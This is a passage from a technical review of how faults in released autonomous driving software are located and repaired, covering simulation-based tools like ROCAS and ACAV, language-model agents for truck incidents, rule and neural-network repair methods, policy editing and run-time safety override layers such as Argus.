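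The tool next compares the messages between modules in the two drives. Since even identical runs differ slightly, it treats the differences in the first few seconds as noise and looks for the first module whose output suddenly exceeds that level of difference. It then returns to the original scene and changes only that module's settings until the accident disappears. It has to keep the car's earlier path roughly the same, because otherwise the easiest fix would be to stop the car from ever moving. In the example, one of LAV's networks gave a 20% probability that the car should brake, apparently because the truck looked a little like a red light. The software braked at anything above 10%. Raising that threshold to 50% let the car drive on, but raising the car's maximum speed made no difference.

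Narrowing the search to one module is essential. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and a search through all of them found nothing in twelve hours. Planning, the largest of the four main modules, has 222.

Feng and colleagues applied ROCAS to 144 accidents that earlier testing tools had produced in simulation, most of them with Apollo. They grouped the accidents into twelve types, three of which account for 116 accidents. ROCAS found the responsible setting for ten types. The other two were a stationary car struck from the side or behind, and a car with no drivable route to its destination. In both, the software lacked a needed feature, so changing its settings could not fix the problem.

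A setting that prevents one accident can help locate the fault but may be a poor repair. For another LAV failure, in which the car stopped for the wrong traffic light, ROCAS raised the same threshold from 10% to 90%. A car with that setting might well drive through real red lights. The researchers tested the new settings on 200 more scenes and found that the car completed more of its journeys, but they had made those scenes by slightly altering the original ones. They say that the tool can help to tune a setting but not to fix it.

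One clear advantage of ROCAS for work on released systems is that the car on the road need not have saved any messages between modules, because both of the drives ROCAS compares take place in the simulator. Recorded positions are enough if they are accurate and the simulator reproduces the failure. The engineer still needs the software and access to its settings, which usually means working for the manufacturer. If the car uses an end-to-end network, ROCAS can identify the truck but not what went wrong inside the car.

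### Reading the recording without running it

Other techniques do not rerun the drive. This avoids the simulator's faults but makes the quality of the recording much more important.

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that starts from a recording of the messages between modules. The tool cuts the recording into 0.08-second frames and describes each one by whether the car is near a junction, which vehicles are close, and what driving decision it has made. It then groups similar frames and discards the stretches in which nothing relevant happens. In tests, this removed 62% of the recording before the accident and kept 94% of the relevant frames. It reduced one 17-second recording to four seconds.

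The tool then checks the remaining frames against rules drawn from California's driver handbook and traffic laws, and examines each suspicious frame on a graph of distance along the car's path against time. The car's plan is a curve, and every other vehicle is a block showing when and where it will be in the way. ACAV draws the blocks twice, first as the car predicted them and then as they turned out in the rest of the recording. If the curve misses the predicted block but hits the real one, the prediction was wrong. If it hits a block that the car had predicted correctly, the fault lies in planning. If the plan was safe but the car did not follow it, the car was out of control, for example because it skidded.

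In the researchers' example, a car overtakes one vehicle at a junction and collides with another. It had failed to predict the second vehicle's path until the two were less than 14 metres apart. At 39 kilometres per hour, that left about 1.3 seconds, so its decision to give way was correct but too late.

Sun and colleagues tested ACAV on 110 accidents that they had generated with Apollo 7.0 in a simulator. It identified at least one cause in 103 of them (93.64%). They also planted faults in Apollo and collected 1,206 more accidents. This second test is more informative because the researchers knew what they had broken. ACAV correctly identified causes in 96.44% of the accidents due to prediction and 85.73% of those due to planning.

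In the first test, the tool reported 264 causes across the 103 recordings, and "vehicle out of control" came up 103 times. If that means once per accident, the label doesn't help distinguish one accident from another. The total also fits poorly with DVCA's assumption of a single faulty module, although some of the 264 are probably steps in one chain of events rather than separate faults.

None of the five kinds of cause that ACAV detects is a perception fault. The tool reconstructs what really happened from the same car's later messages, so an object that perception never reported would not appear in either version of the graph. ACAV is also limited by what the car logs. When Sun and colleagues tried the method on Autoware, another open-source driving system, the messages lacked two pieces of information that Apollo's contain, so ACAV could not detect two of its five causes.

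Engineers can also read logs by hand, as Betz and colleagues did in 2019 after an autonomous race car crashed. Shaw and colleagues report that Betz's team examined the logs for the car's perception, planner decisions, motion and surroundings, and arranged these into a step-by-step account of the crash. This method requires good logs and engineers who understand the car, but no simulator or special software. However, this example covers only one crash, and the method would not scale to a large fleet because experts must read everything.

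### From a ticket and one recording

To automate this kind of reading, Seegers and colleagues built language-model agents for Volvo's haulage trucks. The agents take a ticket, one recording and the source code with its history, and produce a timeline of the incident and ranked explanations, each with the code it points to.

The method first splits the ticket into what the reporter saw and what the reporter thinks caused it. All the agents receive the observations, but only one receives the theory, and it must look for evidence both for and against it. In early experiments, a single agent tended to adopt the reporter's explanation and stop there. The next step finds the last moment the truck was working normally and the first error after it, since the time on the ticket can be off by minutes. Ordinary programs then pick out unusual signals and state changes around those moments, and a language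 model condenses them into the timeline. In an earlier version, every agent searched the recording separately, at a median cost of about $21 per incident. Searching it once reduced this to $8.69.

Four agents then work separately on every incident. The first starts from the symptom and works down a tree of possible causes. The second repeatedly asks why each event happened and compares where the problem occurred with where it could have occurred but did not. The third traces messages and function calls through the code, and the fourth looks for a recent change that might have caused the problem. If the ticket contains the reporter's own theory, a fifth agent works from that. Each agent must record any evidence against its own explanation. Finally, the system merges similar explanations and ranks them, giving extra weight to those that several agents reached independently.

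Seegers and colleagues chose the twelve solved incidents for their variety and had not used any of them to tune the method. At least one came from a deliberate rollover test and not from ordinary service. They hid the fix and everything that came after it. For comparison, they gave the same incidents to a single agent with the same model and tools. They then counted how often each approach named a part of the code that the engineers had really changed:

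| Level of detail | Group, top three explanations | Single agent, top three | Group, first explanation | Single agent, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | 11 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| File | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Function | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The group did better at every level, but not by enough to show that it is the better approach. At the file level, the two approaches differed on only four incidents. The group did better on three and the single agent on one. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur more than half the time. The single agent cost only $0.94 per incident, so for the price of one group analysis an engineer could run it nine times and compare the answers. The researchers did not try this.

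In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp and in some repeated runs drove onto it. The truck searched for undrivable ground only below a certain speed, so when it briefly exceeded its speed limit, the search switched off and it missed the edge. The reporter had noticed the excess speed but blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's explanations also blamed the speed control. In the group, an agent that had never seen the reporter's theory found the connection between the speed and the search, but its explanation was ranked third because no other agent had found it.

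The reporter is sometimes right. In another incident, the agent that examined the reporter's theory produced an explanation that no other agent found and that both experts gave full marks, so discarding the theories in tickets would have lost it.

Judging whether the explanations were right proved much harder. One engineer accepted the explanations in nine incidents and the other in four, although both belonged to the team responsible for the driving software and compared each explanation with the known fix on the same written scale. The stricter engineer accepted nothing that the other had rejected, so their judgments were not random. They seem to have disagreed about how complete an explanation must be. A study with only one of them would have reported a success rate of either 75% or 33%.

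The group also sometimes found the right code without explaining the failure convincingly, or the reverse. In three incidents it named a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation. In a fourth, both accepted the first explanation although it pointed to none of the 17 files in the fix. The timeline may be the most dependable product. Both engineers judged that it at least narrowed the search to the right area in eight incidents, including two in which they had rejected every explanation. But they already knew the fix, which makes a timeline look more helpful than it might to someone still searching.

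This method might miss the fault in the late stop. Its first step looks for anomalies, and Seegers and colleagues warn that a missing message, or a value within its usual range, may never be added to the timeline. The cyclist's one-second absence from the perception messages is such a fault. The method also doesn't rerun the system, so its explanations remain untested. The researchers suggest generating simulator scenes from the timeline to check each explanation. This would combine the two approaches, using the log to narrow down the possible causes and a rerun to show whether changing one of them prevents the failure.

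### Access and evidence

Techniques that rerun a drive need little recorded data from the car but a faithful simulator, while those that work only from the recording depend on what the car saved.

| Technique | Access it needs | Tried on real field failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Reloading saved states (Minnerup and colleagues) | A component's memory from the moment of failure, and the matching build | Unclear; Shaw and colleagues list it among studies with real-world data or surroundings |
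| Removing road users (Arcaini and colleagues) | A scene that fails in simulation, and software that runs there | No, simulation only |
| Coverage ranking of one isolated calculation (Wan and colleagues) | Source code, one faulty run of a module and one similar correct run | No, one bug from a testing tool |
| Ideal substitutes, DVCA (Wan and colleagues) | A repeatable scene, the true position of everything in it, and control over messages between modules | No, eight Apollo bugs rebuilt in simulation, plus planted faults |
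| Changing scene and settings, ROCAS (Feng and colleagues) | Recorded positions, a simulator, the software and its settings | No, 144 simulated accidents |
| Causal analysis of recordings, ACAV (Sun and colleagues) | Recorded messages from perception, prediction and planning | No, 110 simulated accidents and 1,206 with planted faults |
| Reading logs by hand (Betz and colleagues) | Detailed vehicle logs and engineers who know the system | Yes, one crash, of a race car and not a vehicle in ordinary service |
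| Agents reading a ticket and recording (Seegers and colleagues) | A ticket, one full recording, source code and its history | Possibly; twelve company incidents, with no count of those from customer sites |

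## Changing the code, rules or neural networks of a finished system

After engineers locate a fault, they still have to remove it without breaking anything else. Fixing the late stop for the cyclist meant changing one number. Many repairs are larger, and they are harder after release because, as Shaw and colleagues point out, engineers then have to modify a finished system.

### What limits a change after release

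The modules of a finished system exchange messages in a fixed format. Suppose the engineer wants the tracking code to report the cyclist immediately but mark her as uncertain, instead of waiting for ten detections or three. If the format has no field for uncertainty, the engineer has to change the format and the planning code as well as the tracking code.

Other modules can also depend on undocumented behaviour. The planning team may have tuned the car's braking using only objects that had been detected at least ten times. Lowering the threshold to three could invalidate that tuning, even though the planning code hasn't changed.

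The manufacturer may not own the faulty part. If it bought a camera as a sealed unit with a vision network inside, it can either ask the supplier for a repair or work around the fault in its own code. The supplier may also withhold the training data, in which case the manufacturer can't use any method that needs it.

The car's computer also limits what engineers can change. The vision network has to process ten images per second, so a larger network might recognise cyclists better but run too slowly, and replacing the computer in every car is expensive. If the car runs a compressed copy of a larger model, as in NVIDIA's design, engineers who repair the large model must compress it again and check that the repair still works in the new copy.

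Finally, one fix may have to work on several versions of the hardware. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study of 235 bugs in openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that runs on many makes of car. The largest group, 31.48%, involved the interface with different car models, followed by planning and control at 25.95%. openpilot's developers support cars they did not design, so a manufacturer with only a few models of its own would probably see fewer such bugs. But a fleet built over several years can still contain several generations of sensors and computers.

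### How developers repair driving code

Two studies of open-source projects show what repairs to driving software usually involve. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examined 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, using the projects' records up to July 2019. The team searched accepted code changes for words such as "fix" and "error". Two researchers then independently read each change and recorded the developer's mistake, the symptom and the component affected.

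Shaw and colleagues report that repairing the implementation errors in this collection took an average of 104 changed lines. The typical repair may be much smaller, since a few very large changes can raise the average. Even so, a tool that edits one statement at a time would be poorly suited to many of these bugs.

Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked at the repairs themselves. They collected 1,331 fixes from the same two projects, 338 from Apollo and 993 from Autoware, and sorted them both by the kind of code that changed and by the purpose of the change. By kind of code, the commonest changes were to calls from one piece of code to another (23.9%) and to "if" conditions (18.3%). By purpose, the leading groups were these:

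| Purpose of the change | Apollo | Autoware | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving path planning | 9.2% | 27.3% | 22.9% |
| Correcting how data pass through the program | 11.2% | 14.4% | 13.6% |
| Changing configuration or environment settings | 7.2% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| Making modules work together | 12.4% | 4.6% | 6.5% |

Autoware and Apollo differ so much that neither is a reliable guide to a third project. Chen and colleagues suggest that Autoware has more planning fixes because its planning module is larger and it accepts more outside contributions. Apollo works with a wide range of hardware and software, which may explain its larger share of fixes to the connections between modules.

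The sample also leaves out the repairs that would be hardest to make after release. Chen's team included only single-file changes, so that several bugs fixed together would not confuse the classification. A repair that changes a message format and the modules that use it would normally touch several files. Even so, 6.5% of the patterns concerned how modules work together.

Retraining a neural network is not among the 27 purposes in the classification. Developers may have retrained networks without recording it as a one-file bug fix, so the study can't show how often driving software needs that kind of repair. Some of the changes it counts, such as corrections to documentation, could not affect how a car drives.

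Configuration fixes are especially interesting for a released system because they change settings without changing the program itself. Chen and colleagues note that research on automated repair has largely neglected them. ROCAS changed Apollo's settings to find the cause of an accident, but its developers did not offer the new settings as repairs.

Both studies describe work on software that companies use, but they do not sort the bugs by whether they were found on the road or at a developer's desk, or show how manufacturers repair cars in service.

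### Reordering the rules between features

*Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) studies a driving system with four features that each issue their own commands. Cruise control follows the vehicle ahead, a traffic-sign feature obeys signs and speed limits, pedestrian protection brakes for people, and emergency braking deals with other obstacles. When their commands conflict, an ordered list of *integration rules* determines which one the car follows.

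Suppose a car is driving at 55 kilometres per hour past a 50 sign, behind a van doing 65. One rule gives control to cruise control whenever the car is slower than the vehicle ahead. Another gives control to the traffic-sign feature whenever the car is over the limit near a sign. Both conditions hold, and the software follows whichever rule comes first. If that is the cruise-control rule, the car speeds up to follow the van instead of slowing down for the sign. This is a *feature interaction failure*, since each feature does its own job correctly, and swapping the two rules fixes it.

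Reordering the rules carelessly can cause a worse failure. If an engineer moved the speed-limit rule above the pedestrian-protection rule, a speeding car with a pedestrian in front of it would slow to 50 instead of making an emergency stop. It is hard to foresee every such conflict among dozens of rules.

Ben Abdessalem's team built ARIEL to search for a safe set of rules automatically. It works roughly as follows:

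1. It runs a set of test scenarios in a simulator and scores each result from −1 to 1 against the safety requirements. Zero or below is a failure, and a lower score means a worse one, so breaking the speed limit by ten kilometres per hour scores below breaking it by five.
2. It uses the scores to pick out rules that probably contributed to the failures, and deals with the most serious failures first.
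3. It makes a small change to the rules. It may move a rule up or down the list, or alter a rule's condition, for example by raising the distance at which pedestrian protection takes over.
4. It runs the tests again and keeps partly successful versions in an archive.
5. It continues from an archived version until all the tests pass or time runs out.

The archive keeps partly repaired versions because the rules may contain several independent faults. A version that stops the speeding but still brakes too late for pedestrians may need only one more change. Most repair tools are designed for cases where all failing tests have the same cause, so they would have no partial repair to start from.

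Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested ARIEL on two industrial driving systems from a partner company. ARIEL took an average of five hours to repair the rules of one system and eleven hours for the other. Two simpler search methods either never succeeded or succeeded in at most 12 of 20 runs. The company's engineers said they could understand the repairs but could not have worked them out from their own knowledge. The tests took place in simulation, and there is no sign that the company put the repaired rules into cars on the road.

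A manufacturer could use the same procedure after release by adding the reconstructed field failure to its existing tests and running the search overnight. It would need access to the rules and a simulator that gives the same result each time it runs a test. In a simulator as variable as CARLA, ARIEL might keep a useless change because the car happened to avoid the collision on that run. The tests also have to cover the situations that matter. For example, ARIEL can reject a reordering of the rules that endangers pedestrians only if the tests include pedestrians. Shaw and colleagues warn that automated searches can produce repairs that pass the test suite but fail elsewhere.

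ARIEL could not have fixed the late stop, because the fault was in the tracking code. It also cannot repair an end-to-end network, which has no rules to reorder.

*FixDrive* (2025) describes a tool that starts from a recorded traffic violation, which is closer to what a manufacturer has after release. A language model that can also interpret images examines the critical moments and proposes a change to the driving strategy. The tool was evaluated on four articles of Chinese traffic law, covering traffic lights, speed limits in the fast lane, speed limits in bad weather, and traffic jams. According to the paper's title, the cost is $0.08 per violation, which is negligible compared with the cost of checking that a proposed repair is safe.

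### Retraining, fine-tuning and weight repair

Suppose instead that the late stop happened because the vision network fails to recognise cyclists seen from the side in rain. The code is correct, so the engineers have to change some of the network's weights. They can do this in three main ways.

*Retraining* with added images of cyclists in rain can change every weight in the network. *Fine-tuning* starts from the existing weights and trains for a shorter time, usually in smaller steps, so it needs less computation and tends to keep the network closer to what it was. But if the new data show almost nothing but cyclists in rain, the network may get worse at everything else, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. *Direct weight repair* changes only the few weights that seem responsible for the errors.

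Arachne is one of the best-known tools for direct weight repair. It needs a set of images that the network gets wrong and another set that it gets right, and it works in three stages:

1. **Find suspicious weights.** Arachne calculates how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. It looks for weights that matter a lot for the wrong answers and little for the right ones.
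2. **Search for new values.** It tries many combinations of values for those weights, using a method called differential evolution. This creates new candidates by adding the difference between two existing candidates to a third, and keeps the ones that score better.
3. **Score each candidate.** A candidate gains credit for each wrong answer it corrects and for each right answer it preserves. Changing the weights so that the network sees cyclists everywhere would correct every missed cyclist, but it would score badly on the second count.

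Arachne picks which weights to change in its first stage, but once the search has changed some of them, others may matter more than the ones it picked. Adaptive Arachne therefore adjusts the choice of weights during the search. Shaw and colleagues describe one paper that applied the original method to image classifiers for driving and another that applied the adaptive version.

A third variant, DistrRep, takes into account that some mistakes are more dangerous than others. A driving system that confuses a pedestrian with a signpost may kill someone, whereas confusing a lorry with a bus rarely matters. For each type of confusion, DistrRep looks for the responsible weights and searches for a repair. It then combines the repairs, giving priority to the riskiest mistakes. Someone has to set the risk levels first, and a manufacturer could base them on its hazard analysis.

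### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose a network classifies 850 of 1,000 test images correctly. A repair that fixes 80 of the 150 wrong answers but breaks 30 of the right ones would raise its accuracy from 85% to 90%. So would a repair that fixes 50 wrong answers and breaks none. The two repairs give the same accuracy because it reflects only the net gain of 50 correct answers.

For a released system, the 30 broken images are the bigger concern. They are new failures, in situations where the manufacturer may already have tested the network and other modules may already rely on its output. If the 80 fixed images show lorries that the network previously misclassified as buses, and the 30 broken ones show pedestrians, the update has made the car more dangerous while improving the network's score.

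Describing a repair therefore takes at least two figures. The *repair rate* is the share of wrong answers that become right, here 80 of 150, or 53%. The *negative flip rate* is the share of all inputs that go from right to wrong, here 30 of 1,000, or 3%. The two percentages have different denominators, so comparing them directly makes the repair look better than it is.

### Sixteen methods compared

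*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest comparison of such repairs. It covers 16 methods on five image-classification tasks, ranging from handwritten digits with an 8-layer network to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a 249-layer network. The team ran each method three times and used separate images to make and judge the repairs, whereas some earlier papers had used the same images for both.

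The researchers grouped the methods by how much of the network they work on. The first two columns of figures below are averages from the study. The last two apply those averages to an imaginary network that gets 860 of 1,000 images right.

| What the method changes | Wrong answers corrected | All inputs newly broken | Fixed per 1,000 images | Broken per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model, mostly by retraining or fine-tuning | 14.82% | 1.94% | 21 | 19 |
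| Particular layers | 5.99% | 0.94% | 8 | 9 |
| Particular neurons and their weights | 7.32% | 1.72% | 10 | 17 |

The last two columns are only an illustration, because the averages combine networks of very different accuracy, but they show how small the net benefit can be. On this network, a method that corrects 15% of errors and breaks 2% of inputs would leave the total number of errors almost unchanged. The measured changes in accuracy fit this pattern, with an average rise of 0.17% for the first group and average falls of 0.50% and 1.01% for the other two.

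Arachne's results are a real version of the worked example. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it corrected about 37 of the 5,000 test images but introduced about as many new errors, so accuracy barely changed, from 86.22% to 86.21%. On ImageNet, it ran for nearly eight hours and corrected about 24 of some 7,000 errors, while introducing slightly more new errors than it corrected.

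In general, the methods that corrected the most errors also caused the most new ones. Editable Training, a retraining method, corrected 36.49% of errors but caused new errors on 12.39% of inputs. GenMuNN caused almost no new errors, but it corrected none on four of the five tasks. Of the 63 combinations of method and task that worked at all, only 11 corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of those used whole-model methods.

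HUDD, which retrains the network on representative failures, gave some of the best gains in accuracy, but it consistently made networks easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to the image. Engineers who tested only on ordinary images would miss this.

The results also got worse as the networks grew. Apricot, which trains 20 extra models on different parts of the training data to work out how the weights should change, corrected over 70% of errors on handwritten digits. It corrected 2.62% on a harder task with a larger network, and on ImageNet it lowered accuracy by more than ten per cent. The tasks got harder as the networks got larger, so it is difficult to say which caused the decline. Either way, the trend is discouraging for driving, because NVIDIA's compressed in-car model has about 2 billion parameters, roughly 250 times as many as the ImageNet network in this study.

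Fine-tuning scaled better, and the researchers recommend it for large models. It took longer than Arachne, with two of the fine-tuning methods needing 25 to 35 hours on ImageNet, but that delay matters little to a manufacturer preparing an update.

The comparison is less fair to DistrRep, which is meant to reduce dangerous mistakes even if harmless ones increase. It was among the worst methods for overall accuracy, but the study's measures count every mistake equally. They cannot show how many dangerous mistakes it removed, which a manufacturer would want to know.

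All 16 methods worked on research models that give one label to a whole image. A car's vision network has to find several objects in each image and follow them over time, and one wrong label may have no effect on the drive. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a repair would have prevented a late stop, but it does help explain why companies have been slow to adopt such tools. In an interview study cited by You and colleagues, practitioners doubted that the methods worked and feared they would harm the network's other properties.

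### Repairing a network without its training data

Most of these methods need either the training data or many extra labelled images. I-REPAIR is meant for engineers who have only the trained network and a limited set of examples, as a manufacturer using a supplier's camera probably would. It finds weights that affect the failing examples more than the others and trains only those. It corrected more errors than most methods that change individual neurons, but it broke an average of 4.05% of inputs and caused severe drops in accuracy on four of the five tasks. A manufacturer without the original data would have to collect a large and varied set of its own, at least to check what the repair had broken.

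In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) correct a network's behaviour without changing its weights. They record which neurons activate on normal inputs and on inputs that an attacker has altered to fool the network, then adjust or switch off individual neurons where the two patterns differ. Changes to a single layer improved accuracy on the altered inputs by an average of 55%. The method resembles Motzkus and Bernhard's suppression of concepts in an end-to-end driving network, but Ben Hmida and colleagues tested theirs mainly against attacks, on networks that classify images or detect malicious software. To try it on the missed cyclist, engineers would need enough examples of the failure to find a pattern, and software in the car that lets them alter single neurons.

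Another way to limit the damage is to keep the old network and run it beside the repaired one. For example, the system can average the two networks' confidence in each answer, so that the old network's correct answer can override a new mistake. You et al. found that combining networks in this way reduced the number of new mistakes while keeping accuracy fairly high. But the car would have to run two networks on every image, and its computer may barely be fast enough for one.

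### Editing a driving policy

The methods so far correct individual answers. Because a driving system works in a closed loop, engineers have to judge a repair over a whole drive. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, developed a method for this. They start with a trained *policy*, a network that turns the current situation into a planned path. They freeze its weights and add a second network that can correct the path, with a gate that decides when it may do so:

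π′(*s*) = π(*s*) + *g*(*s*) · δ(*s*)

Here *s* is the situation, π the original policy, δ the correction and *g* the gate, which is either 0 or 1. When the gate is closed (*g* = 0), the correction has no effect and the car behaves exactly as it did before.

The difficulty is to know when to open the gate. Guan and Li divide situations into those that the original policy will handle safely if left alone, those that it will not handle but from which the car can still get back to safety, and those that are beyond rescue. The gate should open only for the recoverable ones. Two more networks make this judgement:

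- The first estimates whether the original policy will stay safe. Guan and Li train it by running the policy in simulation. If a drive ends without a collision and without leaving the road, they label every moment of it safe. If not, they label every moment up to the failure unsafe.
- The second estimates whether a correction can bring the car back to a situation the original policy can handle. In the theory behind it, a return in *T* steps scores β to the power *T*, where β is slightly below 1, and a crash scores 0. With β at 0.99, a return in 20 steps scores 0.82, so a faster recovery scores higher.

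The correcting network learns by trial and error in simulation and receives a reward for each successful return. On the road, the gate would open when the first estimate falls below 0.3 and the second is at least 0.1, and close when the first rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 keeps the gate from opening and closing rapidly.

In one example, a car slows for a red light while another vehicle enters from the side and stops to let it pass. The car keeps slowing, the other vehicle sets off again, and they collide. With the edited policy, the gate opens three times, for 2.1 seconds in total, and the car speeds up slightly and passes with 53 centimetres to spare. Guan and Li then removed the corrections one at a time and found that the car crashed when either the first or the second was missing.

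They tested the method on 1,708 scenarios in nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving with a simulator. For comparison, they used the same unsafe scenarios to train all the weights of the original policy by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards.

| | Original policy | Edited policy | All weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios made safe (of 244) | – | 117 | 111 |
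| Safe scenarios made unsafe (of 1,464) | – | 13 | 593 |
| Safe in total (of 1,708) | 1,464 | 1,568 | 982 |

The two approaches repaired almost the same number of failures, but retraining caused far more new ones and left the policy far less safe than the original. In scenarios that had already been safe, the edited policy intervened for only 1.19% of the time, and its average scores for comfort, efficiency and obeying the rules hardly changed.

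The comparison probably exaggerates the danger of ordinary fine-tuning. Guan and Li fine-tuned the policy only on scenarios in which the original had failed, which makes catastrophic forgetting more likely. Engineers would normally mix in ordinary driving scenarios or penalise large departures from the old behaviour. Editing caused impressively few regressions, but more careful fine-tuning might have come much closer to that result.

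Guan and Li also prove that the edited car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a situation that is safe or recoverable. The proof assumes perfect knowledge of which situations those are. In practice the gate relies on neural networks' estimates, and the 13 new failures suggest that it sometimes opened when it should not have. "Safe" here means only avoiding collisions and staying in the drivable area, so in the junction example, a car that avoided the collision by running the red light would still count as safe.

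The method lies between repair and run-time correction. The original network still makes its mistake, and another network overrides it, but the correction is a lasting part of the new policy and comes from training on that policy's own failures. The method is attractive after release because the manufacturer can leave the old weights unchanged and needs no record of the original training data. The manufacturer does need a simulator that reproduces the failures, access to the policy's internal representation of the scene, and enough computing power in the car for the extra networks. Nobody has yet reported using the method on a real vehicle.

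It would also be a poor remedy for the missed cyclist, because the network that checks whether the car is safe takes its input from the original model's encoding of the scene. If the cyclist is missing from that encoding, the cyclist's presence can't cause the gate to open.

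## Overriding unsafe behaviour at run time instead of repairing it

A manufacturer can also leave a finished system unchanged and add a separate run-time correction layer that checks each planned action before the car carries it out. The layer lets safe plans through and replaces unsafe ones. It needs only the planned path and a description of the surroundings, whereas Guan and Li's gate reads the driving policy's internal encoding. A manufacturer could therefore add such a layer even to a supplier's driving software whose internals it cannot inspect.

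At least one robotaxi company seems to use such a layer. *Waymo AI*, a personal summary of Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes a separate safety validator for the driving model in the car. But the detailed public evidence comes from research prototypes in simulators.

### From prediction to handing back control

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, present a layer for end-to-end driving systems. It works in four steps:

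1. **Predict.** Argus calculates where the car will be over the next three seconds if it follows its plan. It predicts other vehicles from their speed, acceleration and steering, and assumes that pedestrians keep walking as they are. It draws a box around each road user and makes the boxes larger than life to allow for errors.
2. **Judge.** If the car's box will overlap another, and the predicted moment of collision has not moved later since the last check, Argus records a warning. It takes over when at least four of the last five checks have produced one, so a single bad image does not trigger it. (The paper's text says more than four, but some settings it tests could never trigger on that reading.) Argus also takes over if the car is about to ignore a stop signal or has stalled for no good reason.
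3. **Replace.** A simple rule-based driver plots a path around stationary obstacles. It treats anything the car is about to hit as a vehicle ahead, which makes the car slow down.
4. **Return control.** Argus keeps checking the plans that the original system produces, and hands back control after 20 checks in a row without a warning.

In symbols, the car executes

τ′ if *r*(*s*, τ) > λ, and τ otherwise,

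where *s* is the situation, τ the driving system's plan, *r* the estimated risk, λ the threshold and τ′ the replacement.

### A cyclist, a van and a two-second threshold

The simplest measure of risk is the time to collision, which is the distance *d* to an obstacle divided by the speed *v* at which the gap is closing. A shorter time means a higher risk, so the layer brakes when *d*/*v* falls below a threshold θ.

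In the late stop, suppose the cyclist reappears 19 metres ahead of the car, which is travelling at 10 metres per second. The time to collision is 1.9 seconds, so the layer intervenes if θ is 2 seconds. If it measures distance by radar, it does not have to wait for the tracking code. It takes 0.2 seconds to confirm the danger, during which the car travels 2 metres, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car needs another 8.3 metres to stop, which leaves more than 8 metres between it and the cyclist.

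Now suppose the car is doing 15 metres per second, 18 metres behind a van that has slowed to 5 metres per second to turn off the road. The gap is closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 1.8 seconds and the layer brakes hard. This is a false alarm, because the driving system had already planned to brake at 4 metres per second squared, which would have matched the van's speed with 5.5 metres to spare. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), which presents a training method for driving models, notes that predictions assuming constant speed can trigger a takeover too early because they ignore possible braking and steering.

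The unnecessary braking is itself a hazard. If the car brakes to a standstill, a driver 12 metres behind who takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard will hit it, because the driver travels 15 metres before braking.

Lowering θ to 1 second would prevent the false alarm, but the layer would then be no help to the cyclist, because it would start braking 1.1 seconds after she reappeared and the car's own software already brakes after 1 second. Argus examines the car's plan and takes the planned braking into account, so it would probably let the car follow the van.

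### How many failures the layers prevent

Wang's team added Argus to three end-to-end driving systems, TCP, UniAD and VAD, and tested them in CARLA on 220 short routes and 20 long ones. They report that Argus prevented 64.38% of violations and raised driving scores by 150.30% on average. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor that falls with each violation.

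The second figure is misleading because it averages a 53.88% gain on the short routes with a 246.72% gain on the long routes. On the long routes, scores rose from below 1 out of 100 to about 2, and no car completed a route successfully with or without Argus. The short-route results are more informative. UniAD's score there rose from 44.62 to 68.61, and its success rate rose from 14% to 40%. The 64.38% is an unweighted average of six reductions, so rare violations count as much as common ones. Collisions on the short routes fell by 51%.

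One test closely resembled the late stop. A pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle at night, and UniAD hit the pedestrian at about 18 kilometres per hour. With Argus, the car stopped in time. Argus also worked on the modular system Apollo, raising its score on the short routes from 37.16 to 60.56. Apollo scored 52.44 with REDriver, an earlier tool that adjusts its planned paths.

Argus would be slower on the road than these results imply. Each check took about 365 milliseconds, mostly to build a picture of the surroundings from camera images. The checks ran in parallel with the driving model without delaying it, but at that rate four warnings would take about 1.5 seconds. The replacement driver's speed formula also assumes braking at 20 metres per second squared, roughly twice what ordinary tyres can achieve on a dry road.

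*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a more elaborate layer around a driving model whose weights stay frozen. A separate detector describes the scene, and fixed rules score each path the model proposes. If no path scores high enough, a general-purpose AI model uses the camera images to pick one of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. The rules then check that manoeuvre before the car carries it out.

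On 200 routes in Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of unusual situations, this raised the success rate of the driving model SparseDriveV2 from 63.4% to 83.4%. UniAD improved from 32.0% to 69.0%, and the stronger BridgeDrive only from 85.0% to 90.3%. Some of the gain may come from the detector, which the researchers had trained further on pedestrians and obstacles in CARLA. They did not measure that effect separately.

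The layer also made driving rougher. On NavSafe-∞, a second benchmark, SparseDriveV2's comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0. Delay is a larger problem, because choosing a manoeuvre took a median of 4.7 seconds with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The simulator paused during this delay, but a real car moving at 10 metres per second would travel 47 metres. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that the results therefore do not show that the layer could protect a car in real time.

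### The cost of false interventions

About 36% of Argus's takeovers were unnecessary by the researchers' measure, meaning that no violation followed within three seconds. Argus missed about 6% of violations. In a smaller test on ten routes, taking over after a single warning caught every violation, but 70% of the takeovers were unnecessary. Requiring eight warnings in ten checks reduced that share to 40% but missed half the violations.

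The rules in AutoAgent0 show the same trade-off. They give each planned path a score of

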